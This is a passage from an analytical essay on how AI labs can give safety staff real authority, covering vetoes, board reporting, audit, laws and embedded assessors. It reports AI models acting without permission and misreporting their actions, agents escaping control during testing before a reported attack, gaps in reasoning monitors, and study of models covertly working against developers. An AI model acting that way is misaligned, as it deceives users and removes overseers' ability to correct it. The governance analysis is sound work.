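In both months OpenAI acted on evidence of what its models had already done, while politicians and other companies were watching. It hasn't said publicly who ordered either pause. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without saying who has to be confident. Naming the person responsible and writing down the conditions for resuming would let safety staff object if the pause ended too soon.

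### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

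These are good reasons to delay a product. A persistent model that misreports its own actions is especially risky because users may not find out what went wrong until after the harm has occurred. OpenAI published no figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how often the model misbehaved or how far it fell short.

Jain's prominence suggests that safety staff had real influence, and the Associated Press attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. But neither report identifies who made the decision. Jain, who had held her post only since July, may have stopped the launch herself or recommended a delay to executives who already wanted one.

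OpenAI's executives had plenty of reasons to want a delay even if they hadn't cared about safety, because releasing a model with known honesty problems that month would have been awkward. Greg Brockman was due to attend a White House meeting on AI the next day. The company had just stopped training its best models, Australia's prime minister had revealed a break-in at a government website, and Florida was suing OpenAI. Sam Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

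Delaying the model also did the company relatively little harm, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Winning a delay in a quiet month, for a model that the sales team badly needed, would be a stronger sign of Jain's standing.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's next major decision tested the argument that a pause rule makes companies reluctant to admit they have passed a threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Broadly, this means automating research is likely to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

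Under the current policy, meeting this threshold calls for stronger security and closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, among other measures, but not a pause. Defenders of the rewrite would have predicted the declaration. But it might have come just as early under the old rules, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so had strong legal reasons to disclose anything that might matter to investors.

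On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January and said it might wait longer if its safety work went badly. It was also moving more than 100 extra employees to that work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company was acting proactively, without an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

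Amodei disclosed two other delays the same day. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had restricted staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The evidence for the release pause was more specific, because the company had found that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

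Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe lab. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't panic, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

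The press accounts don't mention any role for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule that forces it to, but not that a safety officer could have caused the same delay if Amodei had disagreed.

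Amodei also announced a trial that could matter more for everyday decisions. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, although he suggests 60 to 90 days as a possible industry rule. A waiting period gives safety staff time automatically, and anyone who wants to go faster has to ask for an exception.

### What it costs to overrule a warning

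Labs have launched too few models, and disclose too little about those launches, for us to know how often executives should overrule their safety staff. To illustrate the stakes, suppose a lab plans 20 launches, two of which would be unsafe, and its reviewers flag 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

On average, they flag 1.6 of the two unsafe models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones. If every flag stops a launch, the lab releases 0.4 unsafe models and holds back 1.8 safe ones.

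If the chief executive overrules half the flags at random, the lab releases another 0.8 unsafe models, raising the total from 0.4 to 1.2, and another 0.9 safe ones. The lab gains only if releasing an unsafe model does less harm than delaying about 1.1 safe ones, which is very unlikely for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

| What the lab does with flags | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
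|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 2.0 | 0 |
| Overrules half at random | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Lets every flag stand | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Retests each flagged model and releases those that pass | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The last row assumes a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Retesting flagged models this way releases nearly all the safe models and far fewer unsafe ones than random overruling does, though each flagged model has to wait for the retest. If the evaluators only repeat the original test, it will probably make the same mistakes again and most of the benefit will disappear. In the password dispute, the three weeks that the evaluators wanted would give them time for a retest of this kind.

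More than half the flags in this example are false alarms, even though the reviewers are fairly good at their job. Unsafe launches are rare, so wrongly flagging a small share of the many safe models produces more warnings than correctly flagging a large share of the few unsafe ones. A chief executive who reviews the year's warnings and finds that most were false alarms may wrongly conclude that the reviewers are useless.

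A chief executive who understands the tests could pick out the false alarms and do much better than one who overrules flags at random. But overruling whenever a launch is especially valuable could be worse than random, because the most valuable models are often the most capable and therefore the most dangerous. A board needs a list of every flag, every reversal and what happened next to find out which kind of chief executive it has.

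### The case against strong vetoes

The most obvious objection to letting safety teams stop a training run or a launch is delay. Customers wait, competitors catch up, and the older model stays in use, which is a safety problem if the new one is harder to misuse. According to Mathur, Amodei called even six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge by arguing that if the most careful lab stops most often, less careful ones gain ground.

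A time limit on vetoes can solve some of these problems. A veto might lapse after three weeks unless the safety chief renews it with new evidence or the engineers still haven't fixed the problem. Competition is harder to address, because no internal rule can slow a rival. But it is a better argument against an indefinite pause than against three weeks of testing, and an executive who makes that argument should have to say which competitor would gain and by how much.

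Strong vetoes may also lead to defensive refusals. People will blame a safety chief who approves a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice if she holds back a useful one for no good reason. Suppose the reviewers in the example become so cautious that they flag 90% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. They would miss 0.2 unsafe models instead of 0.4, but hold back 7.2 safe ones instead of 1.8. That is 27 more safe models held back for each additional unsafe one caught.

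Such caution could still be right if the danger were catastrophic, but the lab should choose it deliberately. The safety chief should write down what she fears, what evidence supports that fear and what result would change her mind. Someone without a stake in the launches can check a sample of her approvals and refusals each year. Her bonus shouldn't depend on how many models she stops.

The developers may also leave safety to the person with the veto. A researcher who knows that someone else will decide whether the model is safe may stop looking for problems, and stop worrying once it is approved. If there is an accident, he can blame the person who approved it. Under the three lines model, the people who build the product should still be responsible for managing its risks.

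A lab can reduce the danger that researchers will leave safety to the safety chief by requiring the head of research to sign off before she does. He would have to explain in writing why the model is safe enough and list the problems his team knows about, and she would then test his explanation. If the model causes harm, investigators can ask why he believed it was safe as well as why she agreed. Some researchers will still rely on her, but it will be harder for the head of research to say that safety was someone else's job.

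Anthropic's argument about thresholds also applies to vetoes. Researchers may avoid running a test if a bad result would give the safety chief a reason to stop their work. The lab can respond by setting the list of tests in advance and having the evaluators run them, with access to the raw logs. That works less well for new dangers not on the list, so the lab still depends partly on researchers to volunteer bad news.

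These objections are strongest against a safety chief who can block anything indefinitely. For most launches, a veto that the chief executive can overrule is probably enough, provided the written reasons go to the board the same day. The executive can then correct a mistaken refusal quickly, but not secretly. A veto that only the board can overrule makes more sense for models that pass the highest threshold in the safety framework, because waiting a week for the directors would do little harm compared with what a wrong decision could do.

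## Connecting the safety function to the board, auditors and regulators

Sending the reasons for an overruled veto to the board helps only if the directors read them and can question the person who objected. In most companies the chief executive largely decides what goes into the board's papers and who presents it. If the safety chief can reach directors only through him, he can silence her without breaking a rule by shortening her report, putting it last on a crowded agenda or presenting it himself. He can also dismiss her and give the directors his own account of why she left.

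A chief executive may keep safety warnings from the board in good faith. If he is sure that a warning is a false alarm, he has little reason to take up the directors' time with it. But when the directors hear of no warnings in a quarter, they can't tell whether there were none or he didn't pass them on.

### What a direct route needs

The safety chief needs to report to the board in her own words on fixed dates, perhaps every quarter. Without fixed dates, she has to decide each time whether a problem is serious enough to go over her boss's head, and he will notice when she does.

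Her private meetings with the directors should have fixed dates too. If they happen only on request, each one looks like an accusation.

Finally, the chief executive should need the board's consent to reduce the head of safety's responsibilities, as well as to dismiss her or cut her pay. Otherwise he could reorganise her department until little of it was left.

Banks already have a model for this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. Under those principles, the chief risk officer has direct access to the board, non-executive directors can meet her without management present, and the board or its risk committee approves her dismissal. The bank should also announce her removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

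### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024, but at first it had little independence. Sam Altman was one of its four members, alongside Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that it had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards. Altman was therefore helping to assess safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive.

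That September the board gave the committee more power. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter became its chair. A year later OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained commitments before agreeing not to object.

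OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) records the committee's main powers:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
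- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

Directors who care only about shareholders may ignore harm to outsiders, which is a problem with applying the bank evidence to AI labs. The rule about the mission addresses this problem. The power to halt a release that is within the risk limits lets the committee act on a danger that the safety framework doesn't mention, such as sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for in 2025.

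Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing powers, according to Fortune (2025). But they made those powers harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now notify California before materially changing them. Within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must also sit only on the nonprofit's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Otherwise, the nonprofit directors overseeing the company would be almost the same people as the company's own board.

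Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that monitor the restructuring, quotes this testimony and notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee stepped in. Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback. That may be because executives respect it, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

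The committee's ability to find problems looks weaker. Its members are part-time, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It could ask for some, because the California memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about this. OpenAI hasn't published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers an internal test.

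Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director whom the agreements required by late October. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged the public to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

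By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must reach either body. The committee has considerable power over models, but it has no published power over the careers of the people who warn it about them. The California memorandum gives the company's head of safety no right to meet the committee and doesn't require the committee's consent to dismiss her.

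### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences safety mainly by choosing directors. When the company announced the Trust in September 2023, it described five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors.

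The Trust has a more direct role in approving certain Risk Reports and requesting outside reviews of them. But that role comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can revise.

Outside those cases, Anthropic has not announced any power that would let the trustees themselves stop a training run or launch. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and wait for the new ones to act. The threat of removal may make directors more careful, but replacing them would take too long to stop a launch that is only days away.

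Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. A safety chief who relies on the trustees therefore depends indirectly on shareholders not using this power.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only by refusing to approve certain Risk Reports, or through the directors |
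| Does it choose directors? | No, but the nonprofit board it belongs to does | Yes, eventually a majority |
| Who can reduce its powers? | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California | A large majority of shareholders, or Anthropic for powers that come from the scaling policy |
| Must it consent to the safety chief's dismissal? | No published rule | No published rule |

### How internal audit would work in a lab

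Neither directors nor trustees have time to check whether staff follow the lab's rules every day. Internal auditors could do this for them. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier lab could set up such a team, drawing on auditing standards and on practice in other industries. No lab has tested their design, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The lab appoints a chief audit executive who reports to the board and is separate from the product and safety teams.
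2. The auditors study the company, assess its risks and list everything they could examine. They then propose a plan for about a year, choosing the riskiest subjects instead of visiting each department in turn.
3. The board approves the plan. Auditing standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter.
4. The auditors collect evidence from documents, interviews and technical records.
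5. They report what they found to the board, and later check whether managers fixed it.

The auditors can examine the models themselves, the systems around them or the way people make decisions.

| Subject | A question auditors could ask | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Do the classifiers still work when testers try to get round them? | The answer soon goes out of date, and few people can do the work |
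| Systems | Did monitoring run on every test last month? | Auditors learn whether staff would notice misbehaviour, but not how often it occurs |
| Decisions | Did any model launch without a required signature? | Good paperwork can hide a technical failure |

An auditor can answer some of these questions with little knowledge of machine learning. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have found such a gap by listing the month's evaluations and asking for the monitoring log of each one.

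Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, but staff hadn't fixed security flaws that the company knew about. A review of decisions alone would probably have missed this failure.

Auditors are supposed to have access to everything they need. They can learn what the lab intends from its policies and organisation charts, and interviews and incident records can show them whether staff do something else. To check the models and monitoring systems directly, they need technical records, which are also the most useful to a thief. The lab can reduce the risk of theft by having auditors work in a secure room for a fixed time and logging what they open. If the lab still refuses to show them something important, the auditors should tell the board that they can give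 only limited assurance.

The lab can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can work inside its security system, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, though it may hope to sell the lab other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed.

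How often to audit is harder to settle. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite one major model release about every 110 days. A lab keeping that pace would release three models between annual audits. More frequent audits would take time from the evaluators and engineers who are supposed to make the next model safe. A lab could review once a year who holds which decision rights, automatically check every day that its monitors are running, and order a quick review, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident.

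Internal auditors can't stop a launch, and they shouldn't be able to, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. But they can help the safety chief by confirming what she tells the board. If she complains that her team received half the computing power it was promised, or four days of testing instead of 30, auditors can check the records so that directors don't have to choose between her word and the head of research's.

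### Duties to disclose and duties to organise

Governments can require a lab to publish information about its safety work or to organise that work in a particular way. A lab can meet a publication requirement while giving its safety chief no power, provided it describes the arrangement honestly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly concerns disclosure. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't specify whom safety staff report to, how much they can spend or what they can stop.

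Legal enforcement can strengthen a safety team's position, because a company that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A safety chief can remind colleagues that a rule they want to ignore is now legally binding.

The same penalty gives companies a reason to publish weaker rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The groups say it omits both the duty to stop further development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging safeguards, and that it largely covers models released outside the company. OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework still applies and that a legal document need only contain what the law requires. But a safety chief who cites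 the stricter Preparedness Framework may be relying on company policy, not the law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes much further into how a company organises itself. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the controls work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Gomez and colleagues note that the company can choose who does the assurance work, but the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

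The code also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which managers let staff challenge decisions and the people who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives. If a safety chief's bonus depended on the launch date, she would have a good argument that her company falls short of this standard. But the code doesn't prescribe a reporting line or a veto, and words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave companies plenty of room to decide what complies.

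On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments mostly concern how a lab is organised, so a lab that met them would have much of the structure described here. But the Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

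| Rule | Main duties to disclose | Main duties to organise | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | An anonymous channel for staff concerns | Law, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Reports to the EU's AI Office | Assigned responsibilities, resources and risk culture | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law |
| White House Accord | Less clear | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary |

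### Protected channels for staff

Of these rules, SB 53's anonymous reporting channel comes closest to guaranteeing safety staff a route to the board. A large developer must let staff who work on serious risks report a danger anonymously, update them each month on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The law also bans retaliation against these employees, including when they report to the attorney general.

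The protection covers only violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who thinks nine days is too short to test a model may not qualify.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's directors and safety committees, urging it to stop developing models that would be harder to monitor. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that in September all three had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI or called for a slowdown. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle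 of keeping models monitorable.

The report leaves unclear whether the directors had the letter before the dismissals, and the public evidence is not enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. A rule requiring the board's consent to dismiss the safety chief would not have covered any of them. A lab could extend some of that protection to other safety employees by having a board committee review the dismissal of any who had raised a formal concern in the past year. The committee would check that the stated reason was the real one, and could still approve a dismissal for poor work.

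### Embedded outside assessors

An embedded assessor works for another organisation but spends weeks or months inside a lab, examining unreleased models and internal records. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host assessors with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

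OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and other reports give some of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
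| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such a study |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

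Goodfire will act more as a consultant than an auditor, because it will help OpenAI's researchers debug and align the models it studies. This work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't give the board an independent assessment of them.

Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the pilot. Readers should therefore learn when a refusal has weakened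 a conclusion, even if they can't see the missing evidence.

Critics argue that OpenAI still has too much control over its independent assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the company often approves the research teams' members and can choose which OpenAI staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made similar complaints to NPR. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

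OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, according to NPR.

Korbak said Altman overpromised when he offered "employee-like access", and that the company wanted to walk the promise back. Judging by the published terms, he is right that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to question a colleague. thezvi agrees but still welcomes the programme, because the assessors are credible and the questions are worth studying.

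The pilot also clearly improves on the last outside investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Apollo's six people will have four months and a narrower set of questions.

### California's lawsuit

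California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it named the assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack, and that it failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state details of all these incidents. No court has ruled on the claims.

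OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a challenge every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

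Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any he considers dangerous. Such an order could impose organisational duties that SB 53 doesn't contain. The suit also names as a defendant the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee oversees safety. The company had agreed in 2025 to make senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. If his allegation about withheld information is true, those meetings didn't give him what he needed.

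A lawsuit can both help and hinder safety staff. Executives may take a warning more seriously if they think a prosecutor might read it. But lawyers may advise staff to put fewer worries in writing, which would leave the board and its auditors with less to examine. Directors should make clear that recording a concern will never count against an employee.

### Whether outsiders strengthen or replace inside staff

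Outsiders give safety staff an argument that doesn't depend on their own rank. An evaluator who wants monitors on every test can tell her manager that METR will be checking. Kolter's testimony suggests that a committee can delay a launch just by asking for more data, as his did several times.

Outside assessors can't do the inside team's job, though. Apollo will leave after four months, while researchers will keep changing the models. Its agreement covers only selected questions, and a serious problem may arise outside them. Outsiders also need insiders to tell them where to look. Von Arx told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so his dismissal removed someone who knew what they needed and where to find it.

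The danger that outside assessors will replace the internal safety team comes mostly from managers. A finance chief may see two teams testing the same model and cut the internal one. Executives may also delay acting on a staff warning until the assessors have reported, or treat a favourable report on Apollo's four questions as an answer to a question the report didn't cover.

A lab can guard against this when it hires outside assessors. The safety chief should help choose the questions they investigate, and any safety employee should be able to talk to them without permission. Their draft findings should reach the board's committee at the same time as they reach management. The committee can then compare each finding with the warnings staff had already given. If an evaluator reported a problem in March and nobody acted until an assessor found it in October, the directors should ask who received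 her warning and why it went no further.

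## How safety staff gain or lose influence in daily work

Labs settle only a few decisions through formal powers. In May 2026 Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had formally asked for a delay just twice. The company's staff also had many smaller choices to make, such as which data to train on, which passwords to leave in a test environment and how many chips to book for an evaluation. Whoever happens to be in the meeting, or whoever wrote the software that everyone uses, makes these choices without a committee vote.

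A veto can work without anyone using it, because a launch manager who expects a refusal may fix the model first. But a safety chief who is too timid to object will also have no vetoes on record. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider has to find out who asked the safety staff for advice in ordinary weeks and what changed afterwards.

### The risk managers of two banks

In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo compared the risk managers of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialties.

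The 2013 article identifies four skills that help specialists compete for senior managers' limited attention. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four, while Anglo's were strong in only some. The first skill is trailblazing, which Kingbridge Centre's *Gaining Influence* summarises as finding new opportunities to use your expertise. The last column of the table below applies the skills to a lab.

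| Skill | Meaning | What an evaluator in a lab might do |
|---|---|---|
| Trailblazing | Finding new uses for one's expertise | Offer to test a customer-service agent for data leaks before anyone asks |
| Toolmaking | Building tools that other people rely on | Write the program that checks test environments for internet access |
| Teamwork | Learning from other specialists and winning them over | Spend a week with the engineers who will have to fix the model |
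| Translation | Explaining technical results to people who must decide | Tell directors what a customer would lose if the model misused a password |

An academic paper from the same research, *How do risk managers become influential?*, draws on five years of observing the two banks. It focuses on toolmaking, including reworking tools already in use, and on how risk managers build and keep personal connections with decision-makers.

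A comparison of two banks can't show that these skills cause influence. A sympathetic chief executive might make it easier for risk managers both to build tools and to be heard. The comparison also covers influence rather than losses, so it can't show that Saxon was the safer bank.

### Tools and launch criteria

A small safety team probably gains the most from building tools. Suppose a lab's researchers start 400 training jobs a month. Two reviewers who need half a day for each job can check 80 of them. A program that checks the network settings and permissions of every job before it starts can cover all 400, and the reviewers can spend their time on the few it rejects.

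The program also lets safety staff see plans for large runs early. If teams must submit each plan to the program before starting the run, the safety team sees the plan even when nobody remembers to invite them to the meeting.

Researchers will put up with a tool that checks their jobs for faults and can block them only if it is quick and usually right. If it wrongly blocked one in ten of about 400 jobs a month, it would hold up about 40, and the head of research would soon have a good case for switching it off. The tool also finds only the faults its makers thought of.

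Evaluators and researchers can prevent many arguments by agreeing on launch criteria in advance. In the hypothetical Friday launch described earlier, the coding model misused a password in three of 200 attempts. If the two groups had agreed in March that the rate must be below one in 1,000, the model would have failed with a rate 15 times the limit.

A criterion like this also lets the lab work out how much testing it needs. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the model would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 3,000 independent attempts, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. Evaluators who see no failures in 3,000 attempts can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If each attempt takes two hours on eight chips, they need 48,000 chip-hours. They will find it easier to get that time in March, when the head of research has just agreed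 to the criterion, than in launch week.

Relying on numbers can crowd out judgement, though. Mikes's *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* discusses critics' complaint, after the financial crisis, that the continuing expansion of risk measurement in banks was dysfunctional. Measurement also crowded out the judgement of OpenAI's testers on the flattering version of GPT-4o, so launch criteria should also allow for concerns that nobody has measured.

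### When a useful partner stops objecting

Risk managers who have worked hard to become useful may be reluctant to spoil their relationship with the people they advise. In the subtitle of an earlier paper, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions or business partners". A safety adviser who helped design an agent in January may find it hard to fail it in June, because she likes the people who built it and may sincerely believe that her advice fixed the problem. On Dobbin's account, bank risk officers encouraged the purchase of new derivatives, and they may have been partners of this kind.

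People inside a safety team rarely notice it losing influence, because each step looks reasonable. In a hypothetical example, a tool for checking training jobs gives each one a risk score and rejects anything above 10. Researchers complain about false alarms in the spring, so the tool's makers raise the limit to 12. In the summer an important customer's project scores 15, and they raise the limit again. By autumn the limit is 20, and everyone likes the tool because it rejects fewer jobs.

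The lab can record every change to the limit and have someone who neither built the tool nor uses it approve each one. Each year, it can also run the jobs that the tool rejected the year before through the current version. If most of them now pass, either the tool has become more accurate or its makers have given in to pressure, and a reviewer can read a few of the jobs to find out which.

### What staff told interviewers

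People who rely on persuasion also take risks that a formal role would spare them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers at technology companies, found that the companies' practices and results did not match their ethics policies. Because the companies put products and product metrics first, the workers had to rely on influence and personal charisma rather than formal structure. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" who push for change with little support and often at high personal risk. That risk may be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds.

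Influence that belongs to one person can also disappear with that person, as OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently found when it lost Ilya Sutskever.

The ethics study is partly out of date, since labs have adopted most of their safety frameworks since then. But a more recent study of trust and safety staff at online platforms, *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), describes a similar problem. It analysed interviews with 47 current and former professionals, most of whom were or had been managers or directors. It found that "responsibility with limited autonomy", the way companies organised the work, and colleagues' misconceptions about it made difficult work harder.

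Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people between June 2023 and July 2024, and all but two still worked in technology. People who had given up on the industry are therefore mostly missing, which could make conditions look better than they were. But Shulruff and Menking found participants through events and personal referrals, so people with strong views about the profession may have been more likely to take part.

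In a 2025 study, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals, including some from AI platforms, about the time of the 2022–23 layoffs. The interviewees described the weight of responsibility and their dependence on other teams. In another 2025 study, Weigl and Bodó interviewed 19 people, some of whom mentioned a lack of resources.

Researchers disagree about whom these employees are trying to protect. Denyer Willis, who conducted 64 interviews for a 2023 study, contends that they mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking found that a desire to protect users motivates them. Both could be right if staff who care about users have learned that executives respond better to a warning about the company's reputation. Framing concerns this way would make it harder to raise a danger that wouldn't embarrass the company.

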